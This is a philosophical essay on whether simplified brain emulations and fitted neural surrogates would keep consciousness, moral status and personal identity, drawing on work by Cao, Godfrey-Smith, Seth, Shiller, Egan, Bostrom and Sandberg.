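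A neuron also changes itself as it works, and Cao counts those changes among its outputs because they affect how it responds later. It exchanges signals with astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, which directly control some behaviours in fruit flies, including startle responses. A replacement has to do all this, and handle diffusing chemicals such as nitric oxide, in the right place and at the right speed. Cao compares the task to building a green brain. Being green isn't one of a brain's functions, and a green brain is logically possible, but there may be no set of green materials that could perform those functions.

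Her argument doesn't imply that a simplified emulation would be unconscious. She says it is compatible with Chalmers's principle, which doesn't depend on whether a functional duplicate could exist. She is also agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions, which is closer to what existing surrogates do than to emulating a whole person. Block identified the main weakness of her position, which is that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes one towards a biologically chauvinist theory. She accepts this in a note, and people who think Block's Martians have minds will take it as a reason to choose a coarser grain.

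In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) credits Cao with changing his mind on this subject. He argues that functional similarity comes in degrees and that no functional duplicate is perfect. A process that takes a millisecond longer in silicon already differs slightly in function. Gradual replacement would therefore introduce many small differences, and he sees no reason to assume that experience would survive them unaltered.

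Chalmers answered that a replacement only needs to be accurate to within the brain's own noise, because the brain could have produced the same output by chance. Godfrey-Smith replied that neurons' own activity keeps changing them, so differences that are harmless in one operation can compound. He is right that matching single operations isn't enough, as the calculations on systematic errors showed. But ordinary brains also drift over the years without anyone losing consciousness. Godfrey-Smith's argument means Chalmers can't guarantee that a replacement would preserve experience, but it doesn't establish that experience would fade.

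Godfrey-Smith proposes that experience depends on a combination of signalling across synapses and large-scale electrical rhythms. He cites experiments on flies by Bruno van Swinderen's group. When a shape moved past a fly, rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles a second appeared in its brain. They became stronger or weaker with reward and shrank in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, the flies saw a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. The rhythms usually followed the large object, but they became more likely to follow the small one after the researchers used light to associate it with reward.

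These results connect the rhythms with attention, even in brains with no cortex. They don't show that the rhythms produce experience, or that a model has to be very exact to reproduce them. Suppose each neuron's contribution to a rhythm of 25 cycles a second arrives early or late by a random amount. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, the combined rhythm keeps about 99 percent of its strength. At 10 milliseconds it keeps only about 29 percent, even if every neuron fires as often as before. A surrogate could therefore preserve the rhythms with timing errors of a millisecond, but could destroy them if it matched only firing rates.

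However, Godfrey-Smith requires the electrical activity itself, and a computer that calculates a rhythm doesn't have the same kind of rhythm. He thinks a conscious artificial system might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as an animal, but would need different hardware from present computers. *Minds, machines, and molecules* develops his earlier arguments about metabolism into a more permissive view, proposing that machines built from molecules in random motion already meet his fine-grained criteria.

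### Life and metabolism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. The strongest reason for this view is that brains evolved to keep bodies alive. Emotions and moods reflect how the body is doing, and the brain has to regulate its own cells as well as the rest of the body. The neurons that represent the body's need for energy also need energy themselves. In an emulation, the variable that represents the body's energy can fall to zero without endangering the processor.

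If Seth is right, no amount of detail would make an emulation on an ordinary computer conscious unless the computer could also reproduce life. Seth does not rule out real artificial consciousness, but he considers it unlikely on current trajectories and more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth explores may not be unique to living systems. An engineer could perhaps build a machine that has to maintain itself, and we would then need a further reason to think it matters that the machine isn't alive. Functionalists also ask why a simulated need isn't enough, and *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* repeats the comparison with a simulated calculator. That comparison supports them only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which Seth denies.

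Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who also worked on the dendritic theory, defend a view they call biological computationalism. In Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), they present it as a third path between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. They accept that the brain computes but think its physical properties are part of the computation. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* summarises two reasons. The first is that processing in the brain can't be separated into scales, because entangling the scales saves energy. The second is that brains compute with continuous quantities in fluid as well as with discrete events such as spikes.

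The first reason is serious for anyone simplifying a brain, because it amounts to denying the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation depended on. Researchers can test, module by module, how badly a given summary fails.

The second is less convincing. If a neuron's voltage varies over 100 millivolts and noise hides differences smaller than 0.1 millivolts, the voltage has about 1,000 distinguishable levels, and a computer can store any one of them in 10 bits. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that an approximation of a continuous process is not the process itself, but their objection would then be to digital hardware, not to lost information.

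SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) welcomes the term "biological computation" but asks, following the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, why its properties should be essential to consciousness when nobody thinks them essential to motor control. An artificial controller can move a limb without a fluid substrate. A biological theorist can reply that we judge motor control by its results, and that consciousness may not be definable by its results. This returns to the disagreement over whether anything about consciousness remains to be explained once its functions have been explained.

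### Does the brain have a software level?

A related objection comes from a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. *Two flavors of computational functionalism* distinguishes the theoretical claim that an accurate enough simulation of a brain would be conscious from a practical claim, which uploading people depends on. The practical claim is that a computer on Earth, running in real time, could produce the same experience as a particular brain by simulating it at some coarser level.

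EuanMcLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, argues that the practical claim is probably wrong. The claim requires a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, predicts its own future states without lower-level details, and contains everything about the person's experience. The second requirement is also the condition for a good coarse-graining. A computer has such a description because engineers wanted the same program to run on different machines. A brain only ever runs one mind, so this reason does not apply to its evolution. Separate layers also waste energy, and natural selection tends to reuse existing mechanisms.

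EuanMcLean takes his main example from Cao. Cells use the molecule ATP to carry energy, but ATP also carries signals between astrocytes that influence neurons. It breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and makes animals sleepy. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of another molecule that can change their responses within a second. A modeller who left ATP out because it carries energy would miss these effects. Including it makes the model more complicated, and the movement of ATP depends on further details in turn.

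Brains did, however, face one evolutionary pressure to be insensitive to small details, because they have to keep working as their molecules wear out and their temperature changes. The crab's pyloric rhythm, for example, keeps its order across a wide range of temperatures. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the functional patterns of living things to the shape of a tornado, which persists while the air moving through it changes. Cao and Chirimuuta may disagree about whether descriptions at this middle level also apply to non-biological systems. If such descriptions do apply, the brain could have a usable coarse description without anyone having designed a software layer.

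Readers of the post made similar objections. One said that a wiring problem in his laptop affected its behaviour, so even computers don't meet the requirement exactly. EuanMcLean agreed that the requirement can be met to different degrees, and said that brains meet it less well than people assume. Another reader argued that ignoring ATP might just remove a source of error, or that a little extra code could replace its useful effects. EuanMcLean answered that so many mechanisms might matter that at least one probably does.

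If, for illustration, there are 50 such mechanisms and each has an independent 5 percent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one matters is about 92 percent. But the expected number that matter is 2.5, and a modeller who knew which they were might add them with little extra computation. So the objection is strong against anyone who assumes that spikes are enough. To show that an adequate model would take too much computation to run, EuanMcLean would need evidence that many mechanisms matter, or that each one that does requires modelling a long chain of others. He also limits his claim to reproducing the same experience, and leaves for later posts whether a coarser simulation would have any experience at all.

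### Whether experiments could find the right level

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in *Level-Headed Mysterianism and Artificial Experience* (2003) that scientists may discover everything that accompanies consciousness in people and still not learn which level of description it depends on.

Suppose that whenever people are conscious, information is broadcast throughout the brain, certain neurons fire together and certain molecular processes occur. To find out which of these matters, an experimenter would try to change them separately. If the experimenter changes the molecular processes but preserves the firing and the broadcasting, the subject will report the same experience as before even if it has changed, so the experiment can't reveal a loss. If the broadcasting stops, the reports change, but the firing must have changed too, because the brain can't broadcast differently while every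 neuron fires exactly as before. The experiment therefore can't show which change caused the loss.

This is close to the problem that Kleiner and Hoel later stated formally, and it applies to every theory discussed here. Experiments are still useful. If blocking the coupling in layer 5 cells leaves people's reports and abilities entirely normal, a dendritic theorist has to claim that they lost consciousness without any sign of it, which few would accept. Experiments can also show which details affect behaviour, which is most of what an engineer needs to know to match it. Beyond that, scientists have to choose the theory that is simplest and explains the most, as they do elsewhere when two theories predict the same observations. Prinz doubts that simplicity is a good guide here, since a brain-based theory and a functional theory can be equally simple and differ only about systems without brains.

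### Which replacements each theory allows

The table assumes that the replacement covers the whole brain, runs on an ordinary computer and leaves behaviour unchanged. "Fitted surrogates" means one surrogate per region, and the lookup table is a single table that controls the whole body. Most entries are inferences from what each theory requires, because its supporters have seldom discussed these cases. Unlike in the first four rows, simplification is not the main problem for people who hold the views in the last five, because they would already doubt or deny that a fully detailed emulation on the same computer was conscious or had the same mental states.

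| Theory | Point neurons | Mean-field regions | Fitted surrogates | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Yes | Only with enough populations to carry specific information | Yes, if information is still broadcast | No |
| Higher-order | Yes | Only with enough populations to represent the system's own states | Yes, if some states still represent others | No |
| Recurrent processing | Yes | Yes, with feedback and enough populations to represent an image | Only if feedback within sensory areas survives | No |
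| Dendritic integration | No, but two compartments may be enough | No, unless a variable tracks overlapping inputs | Unclear; depends on whether the coupling must be inside a cell | No |
| Integrated information | No, but possible on neuromorphic chips | No | No | No |
| Cao's functionalism (same mental states) | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely, except for narrow abilities | No |
| Godfrey-Smith's large-scale dynamics | No, without different hardware | No | No | No |
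| Seth's biological naturalism | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Biological computationalism | No | No | No | No |

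## Moral status and the survival of the person

People who agree that a simplified emulation is conscious can still disagree about whether it can suffer and whether it is the person whose brain was scanned. A conscious system might see colours and follow arguments without finding any of it pleasant or unpleasant. It might instead suffer as intensely as the original person but be somebody else, as a twin would be.

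Some simplifications may threaten an emulation's capacity to feel, and others its identity as a particular person. Whatever makes pain hurt is presumably much the same in everyone, so it may depend on features that all human brains share, such as certain rhythms. Memories and character depend on details that vary from brain to brain, such as the strengths of particular synapses. A model with realistic cells but generic wiring might therefore suffer without having anyone's memories, while a surrogate fitted closely to one woman's brain might keep her opinions and sense of humour but feel nothing.

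### Grounds of moral status

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. Many say it is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A simplified emulation that behaves like the original is guaranteed to be sentient only if feeling good or bad consists of behaving in certain ways, which few philosophers now believe.

Others say moral status depends on agency. If being an agent only means pursuing goals and changing plans when circumstances change, an emulation that does this as well as the original is an agent. On a stricter account, an agent must act for reasons it understands and accepts. That takes inner states of the right kind, so a machine that looked up its actions in a list wouldn't qualify.

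A third proposal is that a being matters morally if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Some philosophers think interests come from desires, and a desire may be no more than an inner state that directs behaviour towards a goal. Others think nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing, so on their view interests require sentience. The fourth proposal is self-awareness, which requires the system to represent itself as an individual with a past and a future. Using the word "I" correctly is evidence that a system does this, but not proof. If self-awareness also has to be felt, it requires consciousness.

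A behavioural match is enough only for the least demanding kind of agency. An organisational match may also be enough for desires and self-representation, even if the system has no experiences.

Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, notes that a few philosophers, including Peter Carruthers and François Kammerer, think unconscious states may matter morally. Suppose an injury signal becomes a conscious pain only when the brain broadcasts it to the language system. It is hard to see why broadcasting should make so much moral difference, so perhaps the unconscious signal already matters. Conversely, if conscious pain plainly matters far more than the unconscious signal, then consciousness must be more than broadcasting.

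*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if there is some relevant difference between them, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who would give an artificial being less consideration than a human. This is a good reply to someone who thinks it is enough to say that an emulation is software. It doesn't help much with surrogates, because people disagree about whether the internal differences between a surrogate and the module it replaces are relevant.

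### Replacing the pathway that makes pain unpleasant

Suppose engineers emulate a woman called Ruth in detail and then, as in the earlier example, substitute a surrogate for the pathway that makes pain unpleasant. Ruth still pulls her hand away from a hot pan, avoids the pan afterwards and complains that the burn is agony.

In living people, the unpleasantness of pain can disappear while the sensation remains. Some patients on morphine say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. Doctors can tell because the patients' behaviour changes too, whereas Ruth's doesn't change at all.

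If moral status depends on sentience, and unpleasantness consists of the pathway's effects on the rest of the brain, burning Ruth is as bad as it was before a surrogate replaced the pathway. If unpleasantness instead consists of activity inside the pathway, the burn no longer feels bad in itself, but Ruth keeps her moral status because she can still enjoy music and feel lonely. The burn may also still make her suffer, because the modules that produce fear and frustration are unchanged. Her dread of the next burn is unpleasant even if the burn itself won't be. Surrogates would have to replace those modules too before someone could argue that nothing feels good or bad to her.

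If interests come from desires, hurting Ruth is wrong because she wants it to stop. But she wants it to stop because she believes it feels awful, and that belief may be false. Some philosophers count only the desires a person would keep if she knew all the facts, so they could disregard this one. But it's not clear how anyone could inform Ruth. If an engineer told her that her burns don't really feel bad, she would have every reason, as far as she could tell, to think he was wrong.

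The answer is simpler if moral status depends on agency. An interrogator who burns Ruth until she reveals a password wrongs her by forcing her to act against her own decision, whatever the burn feels like. Ruth also remains self-aware, since she doesn't use the replaced pathway to represent herself. Self-awareness would secure her moral status, but it doesn't determine which treatments harm her.

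An emulated mouse would lose more of its moral status from the same replacement than an emulated person would. A mouse makes no long-term plans and probably has little idea of itself, so its moral status depends almost entirely on what it can feel. If the surrogate doesn't reproduce the unpleasantness of pain, most of the reason not to hurt the mouse is gone.

We can't tell from Ruth's testimony whether the burn feels bad. As with the earlier reports of unchanged colours, she would say the same thing either way, because the engineers fitted the surrogate to reproduce her complaints.

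Ruth's silence wouldn't settle it either, because an operator tired of complaints could block the surrogate's signals to the speech system and leave its other effects alone. Ruth would still flinch and dread the pan but would never mention it.

### Shiller's integrity argument

The doubts about Ruth's pain concern a module whose inner organisation has changed. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that even the right organisation may not be enough, because a physical system can have it in the wrong way. *Implementing artificial consciousness* (Dung and Kersten, 2024) explains and criticises the version of this argument that Shiller published in 2024.

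The argument begins with a problem for functionalists, which is that almost anything has the organisation of a brain if one may interpret its parts freely. Shiller imagines a huge brain whose neurons fire in apparently arbitrary patterns, and a spreadsheet of rules for reinterpreting the state of each neuron. The rules, applied in sequence, turn these patterns into an exact copy of a human brain's activity. The spreadsheet has no effect on the huge brain, and it's hard to believe that the brain has human experiences just because somebody could interpret its activity this way.

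His 2023 report gives an example closer to a surrogate. A computer stores the complete state of a person's brain as a single number and looks up the next number in an enormous table. Someone who knew the code could work out from the number which neurons are supposed to be firing. But like the lookup tables discussed earlier, the machine has no separate part for each neuron, so Chalmers's stricter definition already excludes it.

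Shiller proposes three further constraints on how a conscious system can be built. As Dung and Kersten describe them, they are:

1. The physical states must relate fairly directly to the functional ones. One can learn a good deal about an army from a satellite photograph, but a corporation's condition depends on contracts and accounts. Shiller thinks a brain resembles the army and a computer the corporation.
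2. The parts must act through their own causal powers. A neuron directly stimulates its neighbours, whereas a number in a computer's memory does nothing until a processor reads it and changes it.
3. The parts must persist. A neuron stays in place for decades, but a program may store the same variable in different memory cells each time it runs.

He argues that since functionalists need some constraint to rule out absurd interpretations, they shouldn't assume that the weakest one is enough. He also thinks functionalism is most plausible as a claim about parts that exist independently of the roles they play.

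If Shiller is right, an ordinary computer fails the constraints whether or not the emulation is simplified, so simplification matters only on neuromorphic hardware. The same is true under integrated information theory. Even there, some simplifications would be harmless. For example, a single physical switch could store one bit in place of two groups of neurons, because the switch is a simple, persistent part with its own effects.

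Dung and Kersten are convinced that today's computers fail the constraints, but they reject the constraints themselves. If the constraints apply to all computation, they imply that laptops don't compute, which is absurd. If they apply only to consciousness, they seem arbitrary to anyone who accepts that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Dung and Kersten compare this to claiming that wooden parts make up a house in one way and concrete parts in another. They conclude that people who share Shiller's intuitions should instead deny that computation is enough for consciousness.

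This is a good objection to combining the constraints with the view that computation is enough. But Shiller could accept the conclusion and still claim that consciousness depends on organisation, provided that real, persistent parts have it. An engineer would have the same reason to worry on that view.

### A device that learns to be someone

In *Learning to Be Me*, a science-fiction story first published in 1990, Egan (1995) imagines a surrogate for a whole brain. Nearly everybody has a small computer in the skull, called the jewel, which receives the same sensory input as the brain. A second device, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel whenever they differ. It samples only some of the neurons. Most people "switch" in their early thirties, when surgeons give the jewel control of the body and turn the teacher off. For a week, a computer compares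 the jewel's output with the brain's, and then the surgeons discard the brain.

That week is the first real test of the jewel, because while the teacher is running, agreement between the jewel and the brain shows only that the corrections work.

Two months before his operation, the narrator finds that his body no longer does what he wants. He decides to order apples, and his hand orders pineapples. He works out that the teacher has failed and that he is the jewel. He had always felt in control of the body, but only because the teacher kept changing his wishes to match the brain's. He expects the test to expose him, but the surgeons remove the brain anyway. He suspects that the hospital hides such failures. A quarter of a million people switch every day in the story, so if one jewel in 10,000 diverged during the test week, that would be 25 cases a day.

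Egan makes the jewel conscious by letting it narrate, so the story isn't evidence that a real one would be. It is more useful for showing that even if the jewel is conscious, there is still a question about whether the person survives. At fourteen, the narrator thought of the brain and the jewel as one person with a spare part, like somebody with two kidneys. That view is hard to hold once the teacher fails, because there are then two streams of experience, and the surgeons end one of them.

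According to psychological-continuity views, a later person is you if enough memories, intentions and traits connect you, and if those connections have the right kind of cause. When the teacher fails, both the brain and the jewel are continuous with the man who existed the day before. They can't both be identical to him, because they aren't identical to each other. Some philosophers therefore add that a person survives only if there is no competing successor. Oddly, this makes whether the jewel is him depend on how soon the surgeons destroy the brain. Derek Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters, and that being continuous with a future person is about as good as surviving.

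By the day of the operation, the brain and the jewel have lived separately for two months. The brain has fallen in love with a woman called Cathy, whom the jewel hardly knows. The jewel carries on the life of the man as he was before the failure, but not as he is when he enters the hospital.

A surrogate fitted to someone's behaviour may not preserve enough of her psychology for her to survive. If a childhood memory never affected her behaviour or the sampled neurons during fitting, the surrogate could not have learned it. It is also unclear whether psychological continuity requires experience. If memories and intentions are functional states, a surrogate that feels nothing could count as the same person. But someone who thinks a person is a continuing subject of experience would say that in that case she has died.

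Bodily views differ on Egan's case. If you are your brain, the switch kills you. If you are a living human organism, you may survive it, because the same heart and lungs keep working and the jewel is a large implant. Under either view, you could not survive as software on a distant computer. The narrator's wife, Daphne, agrees that she would survive if an implant replaced a small part of her brain after a stroke. When he asks about a thousand such implants, she replies, "That doesn't necessarily follow." Although she can't say where the limit is, she is right, because small changes can add up to a large one.

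Emulation also makes death less clear-cut. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that an emulation could be destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only its most recent memories, and that such a partial death seems less bad than an ordinary one. An operator could keep the detailed version as a backup when moving someone to a simplified one. But a surrogate's variables need not correspond to anything in the detailed model, so there may be no way to transfer what the person has learned since the move. In that case, the person would lose those memories if the detailed version were restored.

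### Bostrom's outsourcers

Egan's characters want an exact replacement. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom described uploads who compete for work and replace their modules with whatever performs best, because specialised modules do many tasks better than a human mind can. In a passage quoted in *Technology will destroy human nature*, an upload might ask why she needs to know arithmetic when she can buy time on "Arithmetic-Modules Inc." She could also hire a language module to put her thoughts into words.

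Once modules share common formats, they can work together without an upload to coordinate them. Each time a module is replaced, somebody becomes more productive, and experience can be lost without anyone deciding to give it up. Bostrom feared that this could lead to an extremely advanced economy in which no one is left to experience anything.

An upload could refuse to swap, but she would have to compete with those who did swap. Suppose two groups start equal in size, and the one that swaps outgrows the other by 5 percent each month because it earns more and can pay for more copies. After five years it is nearly 19 times as large. Bostrom thought preventing this might require a single authority able to control the competition worldwide. Regulation by separate countries might slow it, provided the uploads couldn't easily move elsewhere.

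*Technology will destroy human nature* raises the possibility that people will be unable to become mindless outsourcers because human abilities are too entangled to separate. A language module, for instance, can't express a thought well without a lot of information about what its user believes and wants. This is a reasonable doubt about early modules, but engineers might overcome the problem by replacing larger parts together.

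The scenario also requires detailed uploads to be conscious and efficient modules not to be, even when they work together. People who think, on biological grounds, that no software is conscious would say consciousness was already lost at the upload. Workspace theorists could reply that modules need some kind of shared broadcast to deal with new problems. If so, competition would preserve the broadcast because it is useful. It wouldn't necessarily preserve enjoyment, because a system with a workspace might be most productive if it never got bored or wanted to listen to music.

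Basing moral status on agency doesn't remove the worry, because if modules combine for one project and then separate, there may be no lasting agent whose plans could succeed or fail.

### Sandberg's rule

People may have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone settles these questions. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals: assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original, and treat it accordingly. A laboratory that has to anaesthetise a mouse before surgery should do the equivalent for an emulated mouse. This lets laboratories apply existing standards for animal research without choosing a theory of consciousness.

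Protecting emulations can do harm if they feel nothing. Researchers would give up useful experiments to protect software, and emulated people would have claims on resources that living people need. Econlib (2016) published a blunt version of this objection in a response to *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulated workers, arguing that if emulations only simulate feelings, giving up human welfare to improve theirs is "nonsense on stilts". The objection is a reason not to let emulations displace people, but a much weaker reason to withhold anaesthetic from a virtual mouse, since providing it might require changing only a few numbers.

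Shiller points out that giving partial moral consideration to beings that may or may not be conscious, as a compromise, is probably wrong either way, since it gives a conscious being too little and an unconscious one too much. He would prefer engineers to build systems that either clearly have the features that might matter or clearly lack them. A simplified emulation is nearly the opposite, because it keeps some of those features and drops others.

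Sandberg's rule also needs a lower limit for simplified emulations. The whole-brain model by Sacha and colleagues has 204 variables. It isn't an emulation, because it doesn't reproduce anyone's behaviour, and nobody should treat it as a person. But many models could lie between it and a full emulation, and the rule doesn't specify how far an emulation can be simplified before the original's moral status stops applying.

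The rule could also give too little protection. A badly simplified emulation might suffer in ways its original never did, for example if a faulty surrogate sent pain signals all day. Linssen and Koene worried similarly about people who could afford only low-fidelity emulation. Safeguards designed for the original might not detect a faulty surrogate.

An emulated person might need simplification to live a decent life. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's work raises the question of whether human emulations have a right to run in real time, so that they can interact properly with everyone else. If the detailed version of a person runs at a hundredth of normal speed, she experiences only 36 seconds during an hour-long conversation with her friends. A faster, simplified version would let her take part, but might put her experiences or identity at risk.

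### When cheap emulations outnumber detailed ones

Shiller mentions Carl Shulman's point that the cost of computing may limit the number of digital minds. Simplification relaxes that limit. Suppose a budget pays for 1,000 detailed emulations, all certainly sentient, and a simplified version costs a thousandth as much to run but has only a 1 percent chance of being sentient. The same budget would pay for a million simplified emulations, and the expected number of sentient ones would be 10,000.

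| | Detailed | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Number the budget can run | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that this type is sentient | 100 percent | 1 percent |
| Expected number of sentient beings | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The simplified version gives ten times the expected number of sentient beings, although each copy probably feels nothing. In general, if simplification cuts the computation per copy by a factor of k, so that the same hardware can run k times as many copies, and the chance that each is sentient falls from p to q, the expected number of sentient beings changes by a factor of kq/p. With k = 1,000 and p = 1, the expected number rises whenever q is above 0.1 percent. For the step from electrical compartments to point neurons, which the 2008 roadmap estimated would cut computation by a factor of about ten thousand, the threshold is 0.01 percent.

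The 1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure this probability. But few of the arguments against conscious software justify setting it to zero. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts such arguments by their force. Some challenge the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness but leave digital consciousness possible, some make it improbable in practice, and some imply that it is impossible. Even an argument of the last kind leaves a small probability of conscious software for anyone who isn't sure that the argument is sound.

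The average combines two very different outcomes. Identical copies are probably either all sentient or all not, so there is a 99 percent chance that none are sentient and a 1 percent chance that all million are. The calculation also leaves out how much each being can feel. If a simplified emulation could suffer only a tenth as intensely, the expected amount of suffering would be the same for both versions.

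The low cost of running simplified emulations makes caution more important but also less cost-effective. If a safeguard costs $10 per copy, protecting the detailed emulations costs $10 per sentient being. Protecting a million simplified copies costs $10 million, or $1,000 per sentient being if 10,000 of them are expected to be sentient. An operator with limited money should therefore usually protect the detailed emulations first. This difference disappears for safeguards that engineers write once and copy for free, such as a limit on pain signals.

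If the emulations' lives are good, then by the same arithmetic it seems better to shut down 1,000 people who certainly have experiences in order to run a million copies that probably have none. Someone who cares only about expected total happiness would have to accept that trade if each sentient copy would be as happy as one of those people. Most people would refuse it, because the 1,000 have lives of their own to lose and because there is a 99 percent chance that nobody would benefit.
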